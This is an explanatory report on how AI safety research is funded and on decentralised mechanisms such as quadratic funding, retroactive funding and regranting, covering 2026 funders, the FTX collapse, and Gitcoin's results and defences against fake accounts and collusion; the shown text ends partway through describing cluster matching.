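# Decentralised funding mechanisms for AI safety work: quadratic funding, retroactive funding, regranting and their record

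## The funding problem and the ways of decentralising it

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems under human control and prevent them from doing serious harm. Outside the AI companies, most of the money for it comes from a small number of very rich donors, whose staff choose the projects. Some decentralised funding mechanisms give that choice to many people, through votes, matched donations or individual budgets. Others pay for work after it is done, according to how useful it proved. Economists and cryptocurrency developers worked out several of these methods for other purposes, such as paying for free software, and people in AI safety borrowed them later.

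### Why markets supply too little safety research

Much safety research is a public good, meaning that people can use it without paying and without using it up. Gasquez's *Public Goods Funding* gives scientific research and open-source software as examples. Once a researcher publishes a way of detecting deception in a language model, every AI company can apply it without leaving less for the others.

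This creates the free-rider problem. Suppose a safety method would cost $1 million to develop and would be worth $100,000 to each of fifty companies. Together they would gain $5 million, so the work is worth doing. But no company would gain by paying for it alone, and if the others are going to share the cost, each company does better by not contributing. Many of the people who would benefit cannot take part in an agreement to fund the work, because they live in other countries or have not been born.

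The free-rider argument does not cover all safety work, because companies pay for research that also improves their products. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, estimated that four AI companies together spent about $32 million a year on their safety teams, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), a conference talk by the head of a nonprofit funding platform, put spending on AI at 100 to 1,000 times spending on safety. Nobody knows the right ratio, so this gap does not prove a shortage, though the free-rider argument would lead one to expect it.

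Philanthropy has filled part of the gap. Much of it comes from donors close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money and careers do the most good and direct them there.

### Who pays in late 2026

Coefficient Giving, previously Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, supply most of its money. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding as $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion on the way for 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) has a higher figure for 2025, $409 million, because it adds up two of Coefficient's public grant lists, one of them for global catastrophic risks in general. The bulletin covers thirteen funders, and these are the largest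 of them, together with Manifund itself:

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker funded mainly by Tuna and Moskovitz | $409m | $1bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund of more than a dozen donors | not given | $100m |
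| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | $35m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | Grant platform for several funders, launched in 2026 | $0 | $45m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | about $15m | $40m |
| Manifund | Open platform for donors and individual grantmakers | $6m | $8m |

The thirteen rows add up to about $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for a little over half of that, down from roughly 70% of the 2025 total. These shares are rough because some money passes through two funders and is counted twice, and several entries are Manifund's estimates. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is one of the less certain figures. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which also covers biological and cyber security, but by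 November it had not published a list of them.

Tallinn, an Estonian investor, has paid for AI safety work for much longer than most other funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63.13 million of funding in its main 2026 round, of which Tallinn is paying $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million.

Government programmes are smaller. The Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has £27 million in total, some of it private money. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts OpenAI's share at £5.6 million. The project's first round drew more than 800 applications and made 60 awards. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on interpretability, control and related problems.

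The largest sums of all are still promises. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three channels through which the company's shares may reach charities:

- Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares into a Public Benefit Fund, worth about $74 billion on 23 November. It has announced no timetable for spending them.
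- Employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, by TechCrunch's estimate, and the company's matching shares would add some $53 billion. Most holders cannot sell for up to 180 days.
- The seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, or $112 billion at the offering price. The pledges do not bind them, and they face a wait of up to a year.

Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that charities in global health and animal welfare are also preparing for a share of it.

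### Why few funders and few grantmakers are a problem

When one organisation supplies half of a field's money, its priorities become the field's, and a project that its staff misjudge has few other possible funders. The organisation's leaders can also end a whole line of work by changing their minds.

According to *We need unhobbled donors*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, cannot accept funds from the OpenAI Foundation because it has to stay independent of the companies whose models it tests. The essay also notes that most AI safety money in the United States is tax-deductible, which limits its use for lobbying. More donors would help with these problems only if they differed from existing donors in the source of their wealth or in what the law allowed them to fund. For example, more donors with Anthropic shares would not help a group that refuses money from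 AI companies.

The other complaint is about staffing. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which announces a public platform for funders and applicants, calls grantmaker capacity a bigger bottleneck than money. It adds that every funder now maps the same field from scratch and every applicant repeats the same pitch. Coefficient Giving also says that staff time is its main constraint. By Manifund's count, 43 of Coefficient Giving's grant staff work on AI-focused teams, which comes to roughly $23 million in grants per person in 2026.

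Still, Coefficient Giving has raised its AI commitments about sixfold in two years, so the shortage of grantmakers can be eased to some extent. It did this partly by hiring and partly by checking grants less. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator, and a $10 million grant for a new mathematics institute went through 12 days after the first conversation. The shortage therefore supports spreading decisions more widely only if outsiders judge roughly as well as a foundation's staff, or at least make different mistakes. Otherwise the foundation could hire more people instead.

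### Who decides, when the money comes, and how opinions become sums

Funding methods differ in who chooses what to fund, whether payment comes before or after the work, and what rule turns people's judgements into amounts of money. A method can be unusual in one of these respects and ordinary in the others.

Decisions about what to fund can rest with a foundation's staff, a handful of invited experts, or anyone who chooses to donate or vote. Who makes these decisions is a separate question from who provides the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used twelve part-time evaluators in 2026, but two men paid for the main round. Its method spreads judgement among more people but leaves the field about as dependent on a few wealthy donors as before.

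A funder who pays in advance has to guess a project's *ex ante* value, the value expected before it starts, while one who pays afterwards can assess its *ex post* value, once the outcome is known. Gasquez argues that judging finished work is much easier. But researchers need salaries while they work, so if the funder pays afterwards, somebody else has to advance the money and risk getting no reward.

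Suppose three evaluators think a project deserves $0, $30,000 and $300,000. The project gets $110,000 if the funder takes the average, $30,000 if it takes the median, and $300,000 if any one evaluator can commit the funds alone. The same opinions can therefore lead to grants that differ tenfold, depending on the rule. Averages and medians favour projects that most evaluators like, while a rule that lets one person act favours projects with a single strong supporter.

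The main methods combine these choices as follows.

| Method | Who decides | When payment comes | How judgements become money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary foundation grant | Foundation staff | Before | Staff propose a sum and a colleague approves it |
| Regranting | Regrantors: people free to choose grants with a donor's budget | Before | Each regrantor picks an amount alone |
| S-process | Several evaluators, then the funders | Before | A procedure turns the evaluators' value estimates into one set of grants |
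| Quadratic funding | Everyone who donates | Usually before | A sponsor tops up donations by a formula that favours many small donors over one large one |
| Retroactive funding | A retroactive funder, who judges finished work | After | The reward follows how useful the work proved |
| Impact market | Investors first, retroactive funders later | Investors pay early, retroactive funders late | People trade impact certificates, which are shares in a project's possible later reward |

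None of these methods needs a blockchain, which is a ledger that many computers keep jointly so that no single operator can rewrite it. A token is a unit on such a ledger that its owner can transfer and sometimes vote with. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that governs shared funds by votes recorded on a blockchain. "Decentralised" can mean that many people decide or that many computers keep the record, and a system can have one without the other. Manifund, an ordinary nonprofit, has run experiments with quadratic funding and impact markets. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction, paid $75,000 in retroactive prizes between July and September 2026. It ran its first round of ordinary grants by email.

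A blockchain can make payments and votes public and hard to alter. It cannot tell whether a piece of research was any good.

### Cryptocurrency fortunes and ordinary gifts

Cryptocurrency has mattered to AI safety mostly as a source of wealth. Its owners gave the money away much as owners of shares or property would have.

The largest case is the cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave in 2021 to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI and other powerful technologies. The gift is usually valued at $665 million. The institute's tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, are consistent with that figure but show that the institute could spend much less. It had net assets of $2.4 million at the end of 2020. In 2021 it received $670.5 million in contributions and lost $123.6 million selling assets,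 and in 2022 it lost another $90.0 million on sales. If all those losses came from the donated coins, the gift yielded around $450 million.

The decisions were entirely centralised. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* describes Buterin's gift as unconditional and partly an endowment, and says he has no role in the institute's decisions. Its staff and a board of five make them. In 2025 the institute spent $46.2 million on all its activities, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities.

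Smaller gifts followed the same pattern. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, received $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency donor in 2021 and $4 million from Buterin.

Tallinn tied a five-year giving pledge, made in 2020, to the price of ether, Ethereum's currency. The minimum for 2024 was 20,000 times that year's lowest ether price of $2,100, or $42 million. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 philanthropy overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports $51 million in grants. Tallinn has occasionally given ether itself. Fortune (2020), which treated a donation made wholly in cryptocurrency as a curiosity, reported a gift of 350 ether to Faculty AI, a London company, for work on bias, transparency and privacy.

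### The FTX collapse

The FTX Future Fund showed how quickly such money could arrive and disappear. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent effective altruist, financed the fund, which opened in February 2022 and gave part of its money through regrantors. Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, reports that it planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly $1 billion. By 1 September it had awarded $160 million across all its causes.

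AI safety's part was much smaller. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates it at about $32 million between February and August 2022, but notes that the true figure may be lower if the fund never paid some of the grants. In roughly half a year, a new donor had come to rank with the two largest funders in the field. The same survey puts AI safety spending for the whole of 2023 at about $46 million for Open Philanthropy and about $30 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

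FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's leaders resigned, saying they expected the fund to be unable to honour many of its grants. Many grantees who had received donations after 11 August also had to return them in the bankruptcy process. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

The fund had also made grants to organisations with close ties to the people running and advising it. Kahn found that it had granted $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview, whose advisers included the Future Fund's chief executive, Nick Beckstead, and the philosopher William MacAskill, who also advised the fund. Those grants may still have been good ones.

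The head of an animal welfare charity told Pollard that effective altruists have since learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. But three years after the collapse, one grantmaker still supplied about 70% of the AI safety money that Manifund counted. The new fortunes also bring back some of the old exposure, this time to the share price of a listed company. Canelakes calculated that Anthropic's fund, the employees' pledges and the company's match were together worth $12 billion less on the Monday after the share sale than TechCrunch had estimated the Thursday before.

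## How quadratic voting and quadratic funding work

Quadratic funding, the matching rule that favours many small donors over one large one, grew out of quadratic voting, in which casting n votes on an issue costs n² credits. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. The second vote therefore adds 3 credits to the total, the third adds 5, and the nth adds 2n − 1.

A voter keeps buying votes until the next one would cost more than it is worth to them. Suppose an extra vote is worth 10 credits to Ana, given how much she cares about the issue and how likely one vote is to change the result. She buys five votes, because the fifth costs 9 credits and the sixth would cost 11. Ben cares twice as much, so an extra vote is worth 20 credits to him and he buys ten votes, twice as many as Ana.

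Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, point out that only a squared cost makes votes proportional to stakes, because only then does each extra vote raise the price of the next by the same amount. At a flat price, anyone who found one vote worth buying would want as many as they could afford, and the keenest voters would decide the outcome. If n votes cost n³ credits, a voter who cared four times as much would buy only about twice as many.

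When people vote in proportion to their stakes, the result reflects how strongly they feel. Suppose a proposal would bring six people $10 each and cost four others $30 each. A majority vote would pass it, at a net loss of $60. Under quadratic voting, the four opponents cast twice as many votes in total as the six supporters, so the proposal fails.

This reasoning assumes that every voter has the same chance of swaying the result, which Lalley and Weyl show is not quite true. When opinion leans one way, a voter with an extreme stake on the losing side may find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to overturn the result alone. But such voters become rarer as the group grows, and Lalley and Weyl prove that the expected loss from bad decisions falls towards zero.

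Their proof covers a single yes-or-no decision in which people buy votes with money. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) also describes versions that give each voter tokens to vote with, for example the same number each. If the tokens have no other use, a person who votes on one issue gives up only votes on other issues. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) describes this token-based form as arguably the most likely to be used in practice, and notes that it had lacked a formal treatment.

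### The funding formula

Quadratic voting needs a fixed list of options, and whoever writes the list has a good deal of power. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, carried the squared rule over to donations. Under their scheme anyone can propose a project, and people support it with their own money. If donors give a project the amounts c₁, c₂ and so on, its total funding F is

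F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Donors' gifts cover part of this total, and a sponsor pays the rest from a matching pool. The following three projects each raise $100 from donors but receive very different totals.

| Project | Gifts | Sum of square roots | Total | Paid by sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 gifts of $1 | 100 | $10,000 | $9,900 |
| B | 1 gift of $100 | 10 | $100 | $0 |
| C | 25 gifts of $4 | 50 | $2,500 | $2,400 |

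Pasquini (2020), in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*, shows another way to calculate the match. Each pair of donors adds twice the square root of the product of their two gifts, so two people who give $1 each produce a match of $2. Project A has 4,950 pairs of donors and gets a match of $9,900, while Project B has no pairs and gets no match.

Because the match depends on pairs of donors, it grows roughly with the square of their number. Doubling the number of people giving the same amount quadruples the total, while doubling each person's gift only doubles it. Splitting donors between projects also reduces the total. If A's supporters divided into two groups of fifty, each funding its own project, each project would get $2,500, and together they would get half of what A gets.

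### Why the formula leads to efficient funding

Let Vᵢ(F) be the benefit, in dollars, that person i gets from a project with funding F, and let Vᵢ′ be the benefit that person gets from one more dollar of funding. Funding should increase until the total benefit to everyone from one more dollar is one dollar, or ΣVᵢ′ = 1. Another dollar would create more than a dollar of benefit below that level and less than a dollar above it.

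Because of the free-rider problem, people stop donating much too early. If 100 people benefit equally, they stop when one more dollar would bring each of them a dollar's worth of benefit, or $100 across the group.

Quadratic funding changes what a donor's dollar buys. The argument of Buterin and colleagues has four steps:

1. Write S for the sum of the square roots of all gifts, so that F = S².
2. When donor i gives slightly more, S rises by 1/(2√cᵢ) per dollar. F rises 2S times as fast as S, so an extra dollar from this donor adds S/√cᵢ dollars to the project.
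3. The donor keeps giving until the last dollar brings exactly one dollar of personal benefit. At that point Vᵢ′ × S/√cᵢ = 1, which is the same as Vᵢ′ = √cᵢ/S.
4. Add this up over all donors. The right-hand sides come to S/S, which is 1. So ΣVᵢ′ = 1, the condition for efficient funding.

In project A, the square root of each donor's contribution is one hundredth of the sum of the square roots, so an extra dollar from any donor would bring the project about $100. Each donor in effect pays one cent per dollar of funding, and stops giving when another dollar for the project is worth one cent to them. At that point, the hundred donors together value another dollar of funding at one dollar. The same is true of C's 25 donors, who each pay four cents per dollar. B's only donor pays the full price, which is right if nobody else benefits.

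Suppose each of A's donors gets a benefit of 2√F dollars from the project. Each then does best by giving $1, and the $10,000 project creates $20,000 of benefit. Without the match, the hundred donors would give $1 in total, and the project would create $200 of benefit.

Buterin and colleagues first assumed that a government funds the match through a tax and that donors ignore their effect on that tax. A philanthropic sponsor can fund the match without a tax, but its budget is limited.

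### Limited matching pools

The three projects above require $12,300 in matching money. If the sponsor has only $5,000, the usual solution is to reduce every match by the same proportion, here to about 41% of its original size. A's match falls to about $4,024 and C's to $976, while B still gets none. Including the gifts, A receives $4,124, B $100 and C $1,076.

Donors also have less reason to give. If the scaling factor stays the same, an extra dollar from one of A's donors now brings the project about $41 instead of $100. Buterin and colleagues calculated that when a project has many donors, they stop giving when one more dollar of funding would still create 1/α dollars of benefit, where α is the fraction of the full match that the pool can cover. In the example, that benefit is about $2.46. Every project gets too little, but if the shortfall is equally severe everywhere, the sponsor's money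 still goes to the right projects.

Pasquini shows that the shortfall is worse for some projects than for others. Suppose the donors in the example had known about the small pool and still settled on the same gifts. One more dollar would then create $2.42 of benefit at A, $2.32 at C and $1 at B. The sponsor loses little from this unevenness, since B gets no matching money anyway. The differences grow when the pool is smaller relative to the need, when projects have more donors, and when gifts are more equal in some projects than in others.

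In practice, pools have been far too small to pay the full match. Pasquini studied two rounds from late 2020 on Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform that has used quadratic funding mainly for open-source software. By the end of the first round, the three main categories would have needed roughly 12 to 20 times their pools to pay in full. In the second, they would have needed about 50 to 120 times their pools, because the pools were smaller and the number of donors had risen from 1,234 to 4,953. Some smaller categories came much closer to full matching, and one had more money than the formula required.

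A sponsor cannot easily fix this shortage by adding money. During the first of those rounds, unexpected donations raised each main pool by 25%, from 120,000 to 150,000 DAI, a cryptocurrency that tracks the dollar. The shortage eased slightly and then kept growing, and Pasquini found no increase in people's gifts.

When the formula calls for 100 times as much matching money as the pool holds, an extra dollar from one of a hundred equal donors brings a project about $2, roughly the same as under an ordinary one-to-one match. The proof that quadratic funding is optimal then has little bearing on the outcome. The formula divides a fixed sum between competing projects and still favours those with many supporters.

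Another difficulty is that the scaling factor depends on everyone's gifts, so neither the sponsor nor the donors can know it until the round closes. Freitas (2023) points out in *Some thoughts on quadratic funding* that the proofs for limited pools assume the sponsor sets the factor in advance, and that nobody had shown they still hold when the gifts determine it.

Pasquini (2022), in *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding*, suggests a variant that does divide a limited pool correctly if everyone knows everyone else's preferences. The sponsor divides only the pool among the projects, in proportion to the totals the formula would give them, and keeps the donors' gifts for a later round. In the example, A would get $3,968, C $992 and B about $40. B's donor would have given $100 but B would receive only about $40, which may be hard to explain to a donor who expected the gift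 to go to B.

Some projects are also worth little unless they reach a minimum size. If A needs $8,000 to hire a researcher, $4,124 may achieve almost nothing. The proof excludes such cases by assuming that each extra dollar adds some benefit, but less than the dollar before. Buterin and colleagues suggest letting people withdraw their gifts until the project reaches its threshold, so that nobody pays for a project that cannot go ahead.

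A sponsor who paid every match in full would supply 90% of a project's money if the project had ten equal donors, and 99% if it had a hundred. Freitas concludes that quadratic funding is a way for someone who already has money to learn what people want, but a poor way to raise more.

### What donors know about each other

In the third step of the proof, a donor has to know S, which depends on what everyone else gives. Buterin and colleagues assumed that donors know each other's preferences and can work out S.

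With a benefit of 2√F, each of A's donors does best by giving $1, whatever the others give. With most other benefit functions, the best gift depends on what the others give. Suppose each person's benefit is 100 times the natural logarithm of F, so that extra money matters less as funding grows. If 100 people benefit, each should give $1. If 400 people benefit, each should give 25 cents, and the project should receive $40,000. But if those 400 people expect only 100 donors and give $1 each, the project receives $160,000, four times what it should.

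*Quadratic Funding with Incomplete Information* (Freitas and Maldonado, 2022) analyses donors who know their own preferences but only the probabilities of other people's. It finds that quadratic funding is then efficient only under "knife-edge conditions", such as benefits that grow exactly with the square root of funding. Quadratic funding is always inefficient when donors are unsure whether a project deserves any money at all, which is common with new research.

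How much this costs depends on how quickly benefits tail off. Freitas and Maldonado compared quadratic funding with a planner who consults nobody and picks the best single sum from the probabilities alone. They simulated groups of up to 200 people, each equally likely to value the project at one level or at twice that level:

- When benefits tailed off slowly, quadratic funding lost about a quarter as much as the planner did.
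- When benefits were logarithmic, the two lost about the same in large groups.
- When benefits tailed off faster still, quadratic funding lost nearly four times as much as the planner in the largest groups.

In the last case the loss shrank as the group grew, so the result is less serious than it sounds. Still, a method that consults 200 people ought to do better than one that consults nobody. Quadratic voting has an advantage here, since Lalley and Weyl's proof covers voters who do not know each other's preferences.

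A platform can help by showing donors the state of the round, as Gitcoin's site did with a running estimate of how much matching money a further gift would attract. Pasquini found that people gave slightly less as the shortage of matching money grew. This is consistent with donors using such information, but gifts may also have fallen late in the round for other reasons.

Freitas doubts that most people would do the calculation properly. If 1,000 people give $1 each, the full formula awards $1 million, and if one of them gives $2 instead, the total rises by more than $800. A donor's best gift depends on that figure and on how the other 999 will respond. He expects donors to give what they wanted to give anyway and hope for a good match. Donors who do this are not following the third step of the proof, so the result will be efficient only by luck.

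### Donors who care about other people

The proof also assumes that donors act alone and consider only their own benefit. Acting alone matters because the formula gives a larger match when the same amount comes from more donors, so friends who coordinate their donations, or one person with several accounts, can draw matching money that their project does not deserve.

Quadratic funding can give a project too much money when donors care about one another, even if everybody is honest. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) proves that this happens if even one donor also values the benefit to another person who gains from the project. The formula already counts that person's benefit through their own gift, and it counts the same benefit again when somebody else gives for their sake.

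The effect can be large. Suppose each of A's hundred donors weights every other donor's benefit at 1% of their own. With 99 other donors, each acts as though their own benefit had almost doubled, and gives $3.96 instead of the $1 a selfish donor would give. The project's total rises from $10,000 to about $39,600, nearly four times the efficient amount.

With a limited pool, the extra money comes from other projects. Miller and colleagues give an example in which one project benefits two people and another benefits only one person, whose many friends donate on their behalf. As the number of friends grows, the second project gets almost the entire pool, though the first does more good.

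The proof assumes that donors are selfish, which fits AI safety badly because most people who donate to it want to protect others as well as themselves. The formula may still divide money sensibly among them, but the proof gives no reason to expect that it will.

The formula is even less suitable when a funder uses it to combine the views of experts. Freitas notes that these experts are estimating how much good a project would do, not spending their own money or trying to benefit themselves. A funder can be more confident in a project backed by ten experts than in one backed by a single expert, but that doesn't justify awarding it exactly a hundred times as much, as the formula does when each expert gives the same amount. One reader of the essay suggested giving each expert a budget to spend on projects or keep. Giving would then cost the experts money, but their gifts would still reflect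 their opinion of a project, not a personal benefit from it.

### Donors who know what a project is worth

The proof assumes that people know Vᵢ, the value of the project to themselves. Someone who uses a programming tool every day has a fair idea of its value to them, but technical safety research is harder to judge. To value a new method for detecting deception in language models, a donor would have to judge whether future models are likely to deceive people dangerously, whether the method would still work on them, whether AI companies would use it, and whether somebody else would soon have found it anyway. Specialists disagree about all of these questions.

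Mistakes do less harm if they differ from donor to donor. If benefits take the 2√F form, and half of A's donors value the project at 50% too much while the other half value it at 50% too little, the errors cancel and A still gets $10,000. But if all hundred overrate it by 50%, each gives $2.25 and the total rises to $22,500, because the formula squares the shared error.

Shared errors are likely when donors judge by reputation. Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who had managed Gitcoin rounds, and six complained that quadratic funding favoured the most popular projects. One said donors picked projects they knew or had some connection to. Another thought that popularity lasted only a few rounds, because people stop supporting projects that are heavily promoted but deliver nothing. Eight interviews are not much evidence, but if this last manager is right, the correction depends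 on donors seeing results, and it may take many years to find out whether a piece of safety research was useful.

Quadratic funding gives well-informed people some influence through large gifts. Twenty donors who understand an obscure project and give $100 each secure the same total, $40,000, as 200 people who give $1 each to a famous one. This improves on majority voting, which, as Buterin and colleagues observe, may give nothing to projects whose value few people yet understand. But the size of a gift also depends on the donor's wealth, and a rich enthusiast with poor judgement can give $100 as easily as an expert can. Buterin and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that society has already distributed its resources fairly.

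The remaining difficulty would exist even if every donor judged perfectly. The proof counts only the benefits to people who give, and many of those who would gain from safer AI have not been born. Suppose a project would benefit 1,000 living donors and 9,000 future people equally. If the donors consider only themselves, the project will be badly underfunded, because giving will stop when another dollar would bring the donors $1 of benefit in total, even though it would bring $10 to all 10,000 people.

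Donors who care about future generations can make up for this, but they can't tell from the formula how much weight to give future people's benefits. If each of the 1,000 donors counts those benefits in full, they are counted 1,000 times and the project gets far too much money. The project gets the right amount only if the donors together count each future person exactly once, for example by each giving future people a thousandth of the weight they give themselves.

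## Fake accounts, collusion and results on Gitcoin

Gitcoin, the platform whose rounds Pasquini studied, is the largest long-running use of quadratic funding. In *Quadratic Funding Ecosystem*, its founder, Kevin Owocki, says it has distributed more than $60 million this way since 2019, mainly to open-source software and other public goods around the Ethereum blockchain. That total is about a sixth of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety and related work in 2025.

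### Gitcoin's rounds up to 2026

In a typical round, organisers vet the projects, set a matching pool of $50,000 to $200,000 and take donations for about two weeks. Foundations, charities and companies supply the pool. The organisers then calculate each project's match and scale all the matches to fit the pool. Most rounds also cap the share that one project can take.

Gitcoin runs these rounds in numbered batches. *Gitcoin Grants Rounds GG20-GG24* (Owocki, 2026) lists five batches between April 2024 and October 2025, which together distributed about $8 million. The last two also used other methods, such as rewards for finished work. The table shows only the quadratic funding in the three most recent batches.

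| Batch | Date | Matching pools | Donations | Donors | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GG22 | October–November 2024 | $1.518m | $294,972 | 28,190 | 496 |
| GG23 | April 2025 | $600,000 | $95,278 | 9,991 | 235 |
| GG24 | October 2025 | $300,000 | $36,657 | 1,286 | 78 |

Donor numbers fell by 95% in a year, faster than the pools or the number of projects. Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective* mentions a narrower choice of projects, a move to a new platform and donor fatigue. Some of the missing donors may also have been fake accounts.

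Most of the projects are tools for people who build or use blockchains. The largest matches in GG23 went to projects such as OpenZeppelin's code library, the news site rekt.news, the identity system BrightID and the tree-planting group Treegens DAO.

Gitcoin closed its main business unit, Grants Lab, in mid-2025. Gitcoin (2025) reported $17 million left in its treasury and two full-time staff. It described the next batch, GG25, as a pilot and said it was considering raising a fund to invest in projects as well as giving them grants. In a Gitcoin forum discussion, one insider called earlier spending of $300,000 to $1 million a month on product and operations, with almost no revenue, "completely insane". Eighteen months at that rate would cost $5.4 million to $18 million, while the five batches from GG20 to GG24 distributed about $8 million over a similar period.

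### How one donor becomes a hundred

Because the match grows with the number of donors, the simplest way to cheat is to pose as several people, which is known as a Sybil attack. If one person splits D dollars equally among n accounts, the project's total is (n × √(D/n))², or nD, of which (n − 1)D is the match. A single $100 gift gets no match, but the same $100 split among 100 accounts gets $9,900, and every further account adds another $100. An attacker who owns the project also gets the original $100 back.

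When the pool is limited, the extra match a project gains from fake accounts comes from other projects. In the earlier example with a $5,000 pool, project B had a single donor and got no match. If that donor splits the $100 across 100 accounts, B gets a match of $2,230, while A's match falls from $4,024 to $2,230 and C's from $976 to $541.

Real people can get the same result by colluding. Suppose two friends each give $100,000 to a sham project and plan to share whatever it receives. Under the formula, their match would be $200,000, far more than the matches for A and C combined, so the friends would get their own money back plus about $4,710 of the $5,000 pool. A cap on each project's share would reduce their profit, but identity checks would not, because both friends are real people.

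Projects may also reward people for donating. Gitcoin removed Pheasant Network and Vine Finance from matching in GG23 for doing this, according to its *GG23 OSS Program Quadratic Funding Results* (2025). A forum user alleged that other projects in the batch had sent money to verified accounts, which then donated almost all of it back. Gitcoin said it was investigating.

Honest donors can leave much the same record. A hundred engineers who have tried and liked the same tool may each give it $1 without having spoken to one another. Their donations to that tool look just like those of one person with 100 accounts, so any rule that relies on donation records alone will sometimes penalise honest donors for supporting the same project.

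### Checking who the donors are

Gitcoin's first defence is Passport, an identity service now called Human Passport. Donors can collect "stamps", credentials that suggest they are real and distinct people. Since GG20, Passport has also used a model that estimates how likely an account is to belong to a genuine user, based on its blockchain activity. The organisers set a minimum score and match only gifts from accounts that reach it.

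This defence depends on a convincing fake account costing more than it earns. In the $100 attack, each extra account adds $100 to the full match. If the pool covers 1% of the full match, the account earns about $1, so a check that costs $2 to pass makes the attack unprofitable. But an attacker who starts with $10,000 would earn about $100 per account, and the same $2 check would barely reduce the profit.

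Gitcoin acknowledges that the model sometimes misclassifies new users with little blockchain history as fake accounts. This could happen to someone who had never used cryptocurrency and wanted to support one project.

Identity checks also do nothing to prevent bribery. For a round on privacy tools in GG24, Gitcoin's partners used MACI, a voting system that encrypts votes so that nobody can prove to a briber how they voted. Gitcoin credits MACI with preventing vote-buying, though it is hard to know how much there would have been without it.

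### Discounting pairs who often give together

Buterin proposed a different defence in *Pairwise coordination subsidies*. Buterin's formula takes the match that each pair of donors i and j would ordinarily add, 2√(cᵢcⱼ), and multiplies it by

kᵢⱼ = M / (M + Tᵢⱼ)

Here Tᵢⱼ measures how much the two donors' giving overlaps. It is the sum, over all projects, of the square root of the product of their gifts to each project. The organiser chooses M, and a smaller M means a larger discount.

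Suppose M is $10. Two conspirators who each give $10,000 to a sham project would ordinarily bring it a match of $20,000. Their overlap is $10,000, so the new formula reduces the match to $19.98. However much they give, one pair cannot draw more than 2M, and n conspirators cannot draw more than n(n − 1)M.

The formula is much less effective against many small accounts. If 100 fake accounts give $1 each, every pair overlaps by $1 and keeps 10/11 of its match, so the attacker still receives $9,000 instead of $9,900. The upper limit for 100 accounts is $99,000, so the organiser still needs identity checks to limit the number of fake accounts.

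The rule assumes that people who fund the same projects are probably coordinating. If two honest strangers each give $1 to the same project and have no other projects in common, it receives a match of $1.82. If they each give $1 to the same ten projects, the match falls to $1 per project. One reader objected that this would penalise people who care about climate change and support every project on it. Buterin accepted that the rule works against strong preferences, but argued that close-knit groups need the subsidy less because they already have ways of organising themselves. His argument is plausible for a family or a club, but much less so for strangers who reached the same view separately.

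The rule changed little in practice. A comparison posted under *Pairwise coordination subsidies* shows the calculated results of Gitcoin's seventh round with and without the rule. More projects lost than gained, but the losses were all about $100 or less. The largest percentage changes tended to affect projects with large average gifts, as expected from a formula aimed at pairs of donors who give a lot.

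### Discounting donors from the same cluster

Since late 2023, Gitcoin's matching rule has treated similar donors as a group. In the simplest version Gitcoin describes, the formula adds together the donations of people who support exactly the same projects before taking the square root. Two such donors who give $1 each count as one donor who gave $2 and attract no match between them.

Gitcoin calls the full version Connection-Oriented Cluster Matching. The form that Miller and colleagues describe works as follows:

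1. Treat every project in the round as a group. Donors belong to the group of each project they gave to, with a weight equal to the share of their money that it received.
2. To calculate one project's match, take two groups, g and h. Let a be the gifts to the project from donors who are in g but not in h, each multiplied by the donor's weight in g. Let b be the gifts from donors who are in h but not in g, multiplied by their weights in h.
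3. Add √(a × b) to the match. Do this for every ordered pair of groups, so that each pair counts twice.
4. Scale all the matches to fit the pool.

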